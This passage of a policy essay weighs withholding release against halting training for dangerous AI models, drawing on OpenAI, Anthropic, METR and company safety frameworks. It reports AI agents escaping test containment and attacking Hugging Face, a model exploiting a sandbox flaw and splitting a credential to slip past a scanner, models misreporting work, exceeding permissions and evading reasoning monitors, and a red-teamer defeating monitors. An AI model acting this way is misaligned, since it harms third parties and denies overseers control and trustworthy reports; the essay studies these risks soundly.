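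That last behaviour looks a little like the power-seeking that people worry about, but the group was still trying to pass a test. Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". Activity fell sharply when many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. If a model had lasting aims of its own, its behaviour would probably depend less on whether its current task was still open.

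Whether a model is pursuing a better score or a hostile aim matters less to the argument about release than it may seem. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a model can be misaligned without seeking power or being hostile to people, and Hugging Face suffered the same damage whatever the agents were pursuing. The difference matters more for how dangerous future models might be, because a model that cheats on hard tasks will usually reveal this when given hard tasks, while one with a settled hostile aim might behave well whenever it recognised that it was being tested.

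### How well the companies contained them

Much of what went wrong in July was ordinary security failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity, but on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI discovered that they had taken over an internal service. It closed the gaps it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again by the next day.

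OpenAI already had a better safeguard, AI monitors that read its models' reasoning. It used them in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may slightly overstate how well they would have worked, since OpenAI had improved them with the incident in mind.

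The company also repeated some of its ExploitGym tests with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT. These additions could reduce the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100. If this result holds more widely, a model may be considerably more dangerous inside the company than when customers use it.

In the worked example, suppose customers would run ten times as many agents as the company does. If all the agents were equally likely to attempt something serious, releasing the model would add about 22 attempts a month to the two inside the company. If customers' agents were one-hundredth as likely to do so, release would add about one attempt every five months.

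| | Attempts per month inside the company | Attempts per month by customers' agents | Share prevented by withholding release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate everywhere | 2.16 | 21.6 | 91% |
| Customers' agents 100 times less likely | 2.16 | 0.216 | 9% |

Withholding release is therefore very useful against misalignment in one case and nearly useless in the other. Its actual usefulness is probably somewhere in between, because the hundredfold difference comes from preliminary experiments on a single cyberattack benchmark, and employees' coding agents have some of the same protections as customers' agents. But a company can give its internal agents these protections without withholding anything from customers, which would reduce the risk where it is greatest.

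Monitoring can fail too, especially if an agent tries to defeat it. As part of METR's assessment of rogue deployments, Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misaligned model. He disabled or deceived the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors can usually read a model's reasoning, and if they had been able to read his notes, he would have been caught almost immediately. METR concluded that defeating the monitors would be very hard for current models. According to 80,000 Hours, Rein estimated that a model that kept taking harmful actions would be discovered within days, or weeks at most.

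### Whether better containment would be enough

A sceptic can accept nearly all of this evidence and still deny that it justifies halting development. The July breach happened in a test with reduced safeguards, partly impossible tasks and inadequate monitoring, and Anthropic's tests were misconfigured. On this view, if companies can correct these mistakes, they can keep training and testing models that sometimes misbehave, just as laboratories handle dangerous materials behind suitable barriers.

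This objection is largely right about what the incidents prove. They show that a company needs safeguards during training, testing and internal use, and that restrictions on customers cannot replace them, but not that halting development is the only adequate safeguard. A halt becomes the natural response only when a company cannot contain a model well enough or cannot tell whether it has done so.

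OpenAI judged that it had reached roughly this point in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities. The company paused some training while it strengthened its monitoring and isolation.

The incident on 20 September happened after OpenAI had begun to introduce these improvements. The new containment was still imperfect, since an agent reached something it should not have been able to reach. But contacting a chatbot is far less serious than breaking into another company, and OpenAI stopped the run. One incident is not enough to tell whether containment is improving faster than the models' ability to get around it.

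Containment may remain difficult, partly because the most revealing tests are also among the riskiest, since companies run them with reduced safeguards. Containment that held against one model also may not hold against the next. OpenAI had tested and validated its isolated environment before July, and the agents still got out. A company that relies on containment therefore has to keep checking it against more capable models, most realistically by running those models with tools.

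## Why withholding a product does not contain automated AI research

Automated AI research can be dangerous even without a malicious user or a misaligned model. A company's models could do exactly what honest employees ask and still help produce new models faster than anyone can test or secure them.

Automated AI research speeds up AI development through a company's internal use of its models. Employees use a model to help build a better one, which they then use in the same way. This doesn't require customers, so a model can pose the full risk even if the company never releases it.

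### How speed causes harm

OpenAI, like the Frontier Model Forum, worries that AI progress could outpace oversight. Its framework uses the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of one generation of progress. It gives four weeks as a fifth of the time such a step took in 2024, so a full step would have taken about 20 weeks.

Suppose the company needs 12 weeks (an illustrative figure) to test and secure each generation. If a new generation arrives every 20 weeks, the company finishes eight weeks before the next one, but if one arrives every four weeks, three newer generations exist by the time it finishes with the first.

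AI can speed up testing and security as well as research, but the company may still fall behind because people have to understand the results and decide what to do about them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. For comparison, Anthropic finished training two new internal models between August and October. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) notes that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, the assessors must also consider whether those systems manipulated the evidence.

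Rapid AI progress is dangerous mostly because it increases other risks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) treats it as a factor that makes other routes to severe harm more likely. For example, someone might carry out a cyberattack using a model with unfinished safeguards, or a poorly tested model might commit sabotage. Anthropic is also concerned about a sudden shift in the global balance of power, which rapid progress could cause directly, even if every model worked as its developer intended.

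### What withholding a model changes

Withholding a model may even speed up research, because a company can use the same computing power to serve customers or run experiments. Suppose it uses 60% of its computing power for customers and 30% for research. If withholding a new model lets it move 10 percentage points from customers to research, the research share rises by a third, to 40%.

The company could instead spend the extra computing capacity on safety. For example, OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Withholding a product also reduces revenue, which eventually leaves less money for computers. Withholding could therefore either speed up or slow down AI research overall.

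One clearer benefit of withholding a model is that outsiders cannot use it to speed up their own AI research unless they steal it. Google warns that somebody with unrestricted access to such a model could use it to develop even more powerful ones. But Google also does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research than Google does. If other frontier developers are in a similar position, a withheld model stays with one of the organisations best able to use it to speed up AI research.

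Withholding models also makes the speed harder for outsiders to see. Anyone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate, as the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains. The acceleration becomes clear only with the unreleased models included. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the systems that succeed them.)

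### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have thresholds for the risk from automated AI research. Some are based on the work a model could take over from people, and others on how fast AI is improving.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": the model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | "Critical": the model is a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months |
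| Anthropic | None | Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or the rate of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause |
| Google | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | The model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |

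The frameworks' responses range from stronger security to a halt in development, and their wording may change. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. Google DeepMind (2025) added a new kind of capability level in certain domains in April 2026. Anthropic used to have a lower threshold, for automating the work of entry-level researchers, but in its 2026 policy it only suggests that earlier thresholds might be sensible.

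One weakness of the speed thresholds is that a company may not recognise it has crossed one until afterwards. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's fivefold measure would let about three years' worth of progress accumulate before it took effect. At five times the normal rate, that much progress would take about seven months.

OpenAI's "superhuman research scientist" test could take effect sooner, but the framework does not specify how to tell when a model meets it. According to the same critique, OpenAI also does not define a generation of improvement or "several months". The critique proposes a halt once an independent body judges that a model can succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person two months. Outsiders could check that more easily, but somebody would first have to create enough two-month tasks.

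Anthropic's twofold threshold would take effect much earlier. The company counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, so it does not have to wait for several months of data. But a twofold change is harder to distinguish from ordinary variation than a fivefold one.

### Why doubling researchers' output does not double progress

Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of AI progress, not how much each researcher gets done. Anthropic (2026) clarified this in April after readers pointed out that its earlier wording could mean either.

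The policy explains the difference with an example. Suppose that in a normal year, computing power for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, together increasing effective compute ninefold. Two normal years would increase it 81-fold (9 × 9), so progress has doubled if the company achieves that increase in one year.

Faster research does not immediately produce more chips or electricity. If computing power still only triples in a year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient to make up the rest. That would be three years of algorithmic progress in one, since efficiency normally triples each year.

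Doubling researchers' productivity would not achieve this. It would probably not even double the speed of algorithmic progress, because researchers must still wait for experiments that use limited computing power. As a rough assumption, suppose that algorithmic progress speeds up by the square root of productivity:

| Researchers' productivity | Speed of algorithmic progress | Speed of overall progress |
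|---|---|---|
| 2 times normal | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times normal | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times normal | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times normal | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

On these assumptions, doubling researchers' productivity makes overall progress only about 20% faster, and doubling the pace of progress would require them to become nine times as productive. The square root is an assumption made for illustration, and the true relationship may be stronger or weaker. But the table shows why a company can report large gains in productivity and much smaller gains in the pace of progress.

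### How fast research is moving

Until November 2026, most of the evidence came from the companies' measurements of themselves. In September Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind this figure, which measures who leads the work rather than how fast it goes. The same month, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still had to set the direction.

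Anthropic's estimates of its own acceleration stayed below double. Thezvi cites at least 1.5 times from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from the one for a Haiku model. Anthropic had already acknowledged in February that its earlier research threshold was becoming harder to rule out and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like.

METR's assessment, the first detailed one from outside, found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

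Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive, on average. This figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it is much weaker evidence than the benchmark scores. People are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without AI, and they may use it for tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

METR had access to internal data that readers of its assessment cannot see. It reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that best informed METR's conclusions, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drives the speedup could help other developers go faster, but accepted that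 the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised an analysis of where Anthropic stood against its own policy.

Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed its threshold. The estimate of 1.9 is very close to 2, and the policy also counts an expected doubling. Whether she is right depends partly on the baseline, which in the policy is the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If AI caused 60% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, other factors alone would have raised the rate to 1.36, and AI would have multiplied that by only about 1.4.

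But the policy also has a separate test for whether automation plausibly caused much of the doubling. That test would be largely redundant if the comparison already excluded every other cause, so Anthropic may mean twice the historical rate. If so, Cotra's reading is much more plausible. The historical rate probably also included some help from AI, which would make AI's true contribution larger. On the public evidence, Anthropic is at or near its threshold, but nobody outside the company can tell which.

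At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders also suggested common limits on AI capabilities across companies, based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI published its models' perplexity results, but they come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

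### What a halt would stop

Stopping training and stopping research use would each interrupt the process by which better models produce better research.

If a company stopped only training, its researchers could still use the latest model to design algorithms, prepare data and run small experiments. The acceleration would no longer build on itself, because the company would have no better model to do the research, but the results would still accumulate. If research ran at twice the normal speed, a six-week halt would produce about 12 weeks' worth of results to apply when training resumed. Some ideas work only at full scale, so the actual gain would probably be smaller, but capabilities might still jump once training restarted. The company would at least have had six weeks to improve its testing and security.

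If a company barred only the use of its models for AI research, people could continue to train models at the pace they could manage without AI's help. This would address the speed of research more directly than halting training, but it would be harder to define and enforce. Employees use the same models for ordinary programming, safety research and work on new capabilities, so a complete ban would also slow safety research. A narrower ban would require somebody to classify thousands of tasks, many of which serve more than one purpose. Outsiders would also find it much harder to verify than a halt to a large training run.

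In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve future ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). The wait gives staff time to examine a new model before it contributes to its successors. But staff can still do research with older models, so the wait slows automated AI research without ending it.

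Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants the law to require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or deploy it internally. Under his proposal, which Mathur describes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, regulators could block either activity, and there would be limits on recursive self-improvement.

### Whether the acceleration will sustain itself

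Faster research does not necessarily keep getting faster. Each generation of models may be harder to improve than the last, and the help from AI may not grow quickly enough to compensate. A simple way to express this is:

Time for the next generation = time for the last × increase in difficulty ÷ increase in research speed

Suppose the last generation took ten weeks to develop and the new model makes research 20% faster. If the next generation is 10% harder to produce, it takes about nine weeks, and if the pattern continues, each generation takes less time than the one before. If it is 30% harder, it takes almost 11 weeks, and progress gradually slows even though AI is doing more of the work.

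The best objection to halting development now is that a single rise from the normal rate to nearly double is too little evidence to tell whether the feedback can sustain itself. METR found that people still control the process at Anthropic and mostly use AI as an assistant. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today".

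There is also reason to expect the feedback to strengthen. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration before investigating. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Pachocki strongly expects AI progress at its current pace to lead to recursive self-improvement. He thinks companies should develop AI only as fast as their confidence in its safety allows.

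The objection is weaker against measures short of a halt. Even if progress settles at twice its old rate, companies have half as long to test and secure each generation. More testers, better monitoring and longer waits before research use might be enough in that case. But if each generation arrives sooner than the last, the time between generations eventually becomes too short for any fixed amount of testing, and the company would have to slow research or stop it.

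## Cases that the distinction does not fit

These differences between the risks suggest that a company should restrict release if the danger is misuse and halt development if it is misalignment or runaway AI research. This rule assumes that each danger is of one kind, and that release and training are the only activities a company might need to stop. Either assumption can be wrong. The potential for misuse may make a model too dangerous to build, and a model that is safe enough to keep training may be too unreliable to release to the public.

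### A pathogen designer that a state could steal

Suppose a model in training will soon be able to help experts design a new pathogen, and the company's security would stop criminals but not a determined state. This is a misuse risk, so under the simple rule the company could finish training the model and keep it from customers.

That would not stop the state from stealing the weights. The harm could also be much worse than from most misuse, and nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading. OpenAI warns that giving more people the ability to create such a pathogen could cause millions of deaths, with few defences available.

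The company therefore has a reason not to create the model at all, but a halt works only if it comes early enough. If a checkpoint already has the ability, the company would have to delete it or move it somewhere much safer, because stopping training leaves it on the company's computers. To stop in time, the company would need tests that show when a model is close to gaining the ability.

Better security is the main alternative. Anthropic suggests that models of this kind probably need roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation, depending on who the strongest likely attackers are. RAND's fifth level is meant to defend against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, so a company at the fourth level could still lose its model weights to such an operation.

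A company can also try to build a model without the dangerous knowledge by filtering the pretraining data. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey of current practice, lists this among five kinds of safeguard. Filtering is a misuse safeguard that takes effect during training, and unlike a classifier, it still has some effect after the weights are stolen. But a state with the weights could train the model on the missing material, and a very capable model might work some of it out from ordinary biology.

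One objection is that a state with a weapons programme would gain less from the model than a terrorist group would, because it already employs experts, and that it might also fear infecting its own population. But stolen weights can spread beyond the original thief, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covers help to moderately resourced teams with expert support, not only to states. A better objection is that another company may build a similar model anyway. In that case a halt provides only a delay, whose value depends on whether anyone uses it to improve security or prepare for pandemics.

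### Employees and executives

An employee with unrestricted access to a powerful model can misuse it even if the company never releases it. Halting training does little to prevent this, because the existing model remains available. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), published by the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

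A company can apply the same safeguards to most employees as to customers, such as classifiers, monitoring and limited permissions. Some staff need a model without these safeguards, for example to test its full abilities. The company can keep that group small and have other people check what its members do.

Executives are a harder problem because they can order changes to the safeguards. Shah and colleagues define misuse as acting against the developer's intent, but a chief executive largely decides what the developer intends. An executive could therefore use a model to cause severe harm without clearly meeting that definition.

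Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has warned of AI concentrating power in a single person or company. Anyone planning a large crime or a seizure of power has usually needed many people to help, and any of them could refuse or report it. A model that can do the work of whole teams weakens this protection. The model might also refuse, but an insider with enough access could retrain it to comply.

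Anthropic recommends that once models can automate research, all developers in the industry should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not use the models to help cause a catastrophe. The controls should bind everyone, including the chief executive, and account for insiders who might modify the model. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone. It plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by both people and models.

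An executive who can dismiss the people who read the logs will not be restrained by logging, so someone outside management needs access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine some of its checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems. These assessors might notice an insider's misconduct, but their announced tasks concern model behaviour and the safeguards against it. A board or regulator would still need to check how executives use the models.

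### Cyber ability

Skill at finding software flaws helps attackers, and it also helps a model escape the software that contains it. Companies run a model's commands in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the commands can affect. The sandbox is software too, so it may have flaws that the model can find.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that works alone for long periods. OpenAI asked it to improve the training of a small language model for a public benchmark called the NanoGPT speedrun, and to post its results only on Slack, the messaging service the company uses. The benchmark's instructions were to post on GitHub, a public website for code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions instead of OpenAI's. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then posted the results publicly. Earlier models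 had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

On another task, a scanner stopped the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never encountered the whole credential. The model openly said it was doing this to get around the scanner.

Vetting customers could not have prevented either incident, though it remains useful against attackers. Cyber ability therefore calls for safeguards against both misuse and misalignment, and OpenAI's framework requires both at the High threshold and above. OpenAI also warns that a model able to bypass its sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

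Halting training stops the model from becoming more skilled and ends the risky runs, but existing checkpoints keep their skill and still need containment that the model cannot defeat. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI assessed paused work in August 2026 before letting it resume. The strictest controls applied to Astra and other work related to cybersecurity, and safety research was among the first to move to the secured systems. A company can therefore stop some training and continue the rest, depending on how well it can contain each run.

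The same skill can help a company test its defences. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. These attempts should expose many flaws, but they could give false reassurance if the models did not try their hardest.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The simple rule also ignores the misalignment risk that release adds by multiplying the copies of a model and the situations they encounter.

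On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October through ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. The reason was the model's behaviour, not the danger of malicious users. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to exceed its permissions without checking first.

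The model completed complex tasks better than its predecessor, and this may have been part of the problem. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that it was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. But it sometimes turned to external tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make a model persistent without also making it exceed its permissions.

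These faults are especially troublesome in a public product. A researcher who knows that a model misreports its work can check the logs, but a customer may believe what the model reports. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users.

The number of situations matters because a failure too rare to show up in testing can still happen often after release. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one of every million tasks. If the company tests it on 100,000 tasks, it has only about a 10% chance of seeing the problem. If customers then give the model 100 million tasks a day, the problem will occur about 100 times a day.

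Real tests can do better than this because they focus on situations likely to cause trouble. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that the company cannot test a model in every environment it might encounter. Tests can also make a model look safer or less safe than it is. In one study, OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about what an evaluator wanted obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

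Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra protected customers, but it could not prevent harm from any use inside OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the deceptive behaviour, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour.

This is nearly the opposite of what the simple rule recommends, but it was reasonable because the faults were a good reason to keep the model from customers and correcting them required further training. Continuing to train the model would have been much harder to defend if OpenAI had found signs that it was trying to sabotage its own training.

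Training can also hide a fault instead of removing it, since a model may learn to look honest to whoever assigns the reward. Seven weeks after the shelving, OpenAI released two new models along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to passages of the card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra and not the shelved GPT-6.1, we can't tell from it how much of the original problem OpenAI fixed.

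### A few vetted partners

Giving a model to a few vetted organisations carries some of the risks of internal use, because those organisations may get a version with fewer safeguards and connect it to sensitive systems. Limiting access in this way may therefore reduce the risk from misalignment less than the risk of misuse.

Mythos Preview went to organisations that maintain important software. If a misaligned model hid a flaw in such software, the flaw could affect everyone who used the software, even if only one organisation had access to the model. Anthropic expects sabotage by AI systems to be mainly a concern inside AI companies in the near term, but thinks it may later become a concern in governments and other high-stakes settings.

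After a developer gives a partner access to a model, the developer can still withdraw that access but has less control over what happens on the partner's computers. The partner therefore needs to limit the model's permissions, review its work and report incidents. Halting training would not make the model already in use any safer.

Limited access can also reveal problems before a wider release. OpenAI discovered the long-running model's behaviour during limited internal use, after earlier tests had missed it. Partners could provide similar evidence from a wider range of settings. But a trouble-free trial with vetted experts is weak evidence of what malicious or careless users would do. Some partners are also independent testers, so banning all outside access would make it harder to find out how dangerous the model is.

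### A finished model already in internal use

Once employees are using a trained model, neither restricting release nor halting training changes what it can do inside the company. The risk may be greater than it was during training. OpenAI says employees can give a model access to more of the internet, as well as Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. A company that halted training but continued internal use might therefore stop training, which it could contain better, while the model stayed in use.

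The direct response is to withdraw the model from staff or limit what it can access. OpenAI paused internal access to the long-running model, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, since a series of harmless-looking actions may add up to something the user would not allow.

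OpenAI then recreated a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company rated everything they missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out, so the low rating may partly reflect luck. OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

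OpenAI has since built Control Room, a system that can stop research workloads from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. But stopping a model does not undo its earlier work. If a company suspects sabotage, it also has to review the code the model has written and any safety tests the model helped to run, preferably without relying on the same model.

### What decides the response

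| Case | Is restricting release enough? | Is halting training enough? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen design, with weights a state could steal | No | Only if the halt comes before the model gains the ability | Early warning from tests, and deletion or much stronger protection of dangerous checkpoints |
| Misuse by an employee or executive | No | No | Limits on staff access, monitoring, and oversight that executives cannot overrule |
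| Cyber ability | No, though it reduces misuse by outsiders | No, because existing checkpoints keep the ability | Containment that holds against the model, and monitoring |
| Misaligned model planned for release to millions | For harm through customers' use, but not for harm inside the company | No, and it may prevent repair | Further training under containment, better tests, and safeguards on internal use |
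| Release to a few vetted partners | No, though it removes much of the misuse risk | No | Limited permissions, review by the partner, and quick withdrawal |
| Finished model in internal use | No | No | Withdrawal or narrower access, and review of past work |

In these cases, the right response depends more on the stage at which harm can first occur than on whether the risk is misuse or misalignment. A state can steal a model as soon as its weights exist, an employee can misuse it once they have access, and most customers can misuse it only after release. That stage has also been moving earlier. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during AI development itself.

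It also matters whether anyone can reverse the harm. OpenAI quickly closed the long-running model's GitHub post, but other participants had already seen the new method, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. The leak was harmless, but if the post had contained a pathogen design, closing it would have been too late. A company can learn from limited use when mistakes are small and reversible, but not safely when a single mistake might be catastrophic.

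A company must then judge whether its safeguards work at that stage. OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment. It relies more on alignment once the model has broader access, and it requires a safety review before each new stage. A company should not enter a stage where severe, irreversible harm is possible and its safeguards are inadequate. Depending on the stage, this means halting training, keeping the model from employees or withholding release.

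The common limits that OpenAI's leaders suggested in November 2026 would work similarly. According to Free Press Journal, developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before AI progress passes each of a series of capability thresholds. The requirement would apply whether the main danger came from people or from the models.

### The simple rule as a default

In ordinary cases, the simple rule gives the same answer, because most malicious people first get access to a model at release, whereas models first get tools during training. A company that knows only what kind of risk it faces can therefore usually rely on the rule to identify the right stage.

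The rule also makes wishful thinking less likely. Judging whether safeguards are good enough is more accurate in principle, but the company usually makes that judgment itself, often under pressure to release a model. Anthropic admits that when a standard depends on strong arguments for safety, developers may disagree widely about which arguments qualify. If a company commits in advance to halt at a certain misalignment threshold, outsiders can more easily tell whether it kept its word.

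A company could handle most of the difficult cases by adding to the rule. It could treat being unable to protect a model's weights as a reason to halt development, even when the risk is misuse. It could also require controls on internal use for every dangerous model, and both restrict release and halt development when a capability such as hacking creates both kinds of risk. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests one exception that would loosen the rule by letting a company continue the training needed to correct a fault, provided it can contain the model during that training.

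The main danger is that companies treat the default as the most they have to do. If a company classifies a model as a misuse risk, it may conclude that withholding release is enough and give every employee unrestricted access. The default is therefore safer as a minimum. A company that wanted to do less would have to justify that in a safety case, and someone outside the company should review the case before the next stage begins.

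## How OpenAI's framework draws the line

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the response to a risk depends mostly on how dangerous a capability has become, and much less on whether the danger comes from people or the model itself. Some misuse risks can halt development, while some risks that arise inside the company cannot.

OpenAI published version 2 of the framework in April 2025, and as of 4 December 2026 it appears not to have published a newer one. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company tracks three areas of capability that could cause harm on this scale: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (its term for automating AI research).

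### High and Critical

Each area has two capability thresholds. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical when it creates a new kind of risk with no ready precedent.

| Area | Ability at High | Requirements at High | Ability at Critical | Requirement at Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external deployment | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without a person | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |
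| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | The same |
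| AI self-improvement | Serves as a strong research assistant to every researcher | Security controls | Fully automates AI research | The same |

At Critical, the response is the same in all three areas, even though biology is mostly a misuse risk and cybersecurity is largely one. OpenAI says its approach to Critical models has to protect against misaligned models and against malicious people inside and outside the company. Those people include employees and thieves, so a halt makes sense even for biology.

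The kind of risk matters more at High. Suppose OpenAI had three models, one at High in biology, one in cybersecurity and one in self-improvement, and its security was good enough for all of them. It could continue training all three. Its whole staff could use the biology model, but customers could not until OpenAI had safeguards against misuse. The cybersecurity model would also need safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI lists no specific requirement beyond security for the self-improvement model, so it could immediately use thousands of copies for research.

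The fewest limits on internal use would therefore apply to the model whose danger comes almost entirely from internal use. OpenAI treats High self-improvement as an early warning. It says that by then it will need to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that a Critical model would require. But it does not specify how much progress is enough or what it would do if it fell behind. A general rule that every High model must have sufficient safeguards before deployment might fill this gap if "deployment" includes internal use.

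OpenAI could meet the misalignment requirement for the cyber model by arguing that the model cannot act autonomously, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that monitoring would catch harmful actions in time, or that the system gives it no means of causing harm. The framework suggests supporting the last argument with "canary evaluations", in which testers check whether a model can get past simpler versions of the company's security controls. If a model escaped from an easy sandbox, that would be some warning that it might soon escape from a harder one.

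OpenAI does not define "large-scale", and it is unclear whether testing counts as deployment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in a test, so a company could argue that the requirement did not apply to them.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the attention to misalignment in internal deployment but objects that only cyber capability triggers safeguards against it. The critique also points out that OpenAI does not say how confident it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection about confidence applies to every row of the table, since OpenAI requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

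### Autonomy without a halt

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or beyond remedy. It puts several dangerous capabilities that do not yet meet these criteria in a second group, called research categories. OpenAI promises to study these and lists a "potential response" to each, but none of the responses is to halt development.

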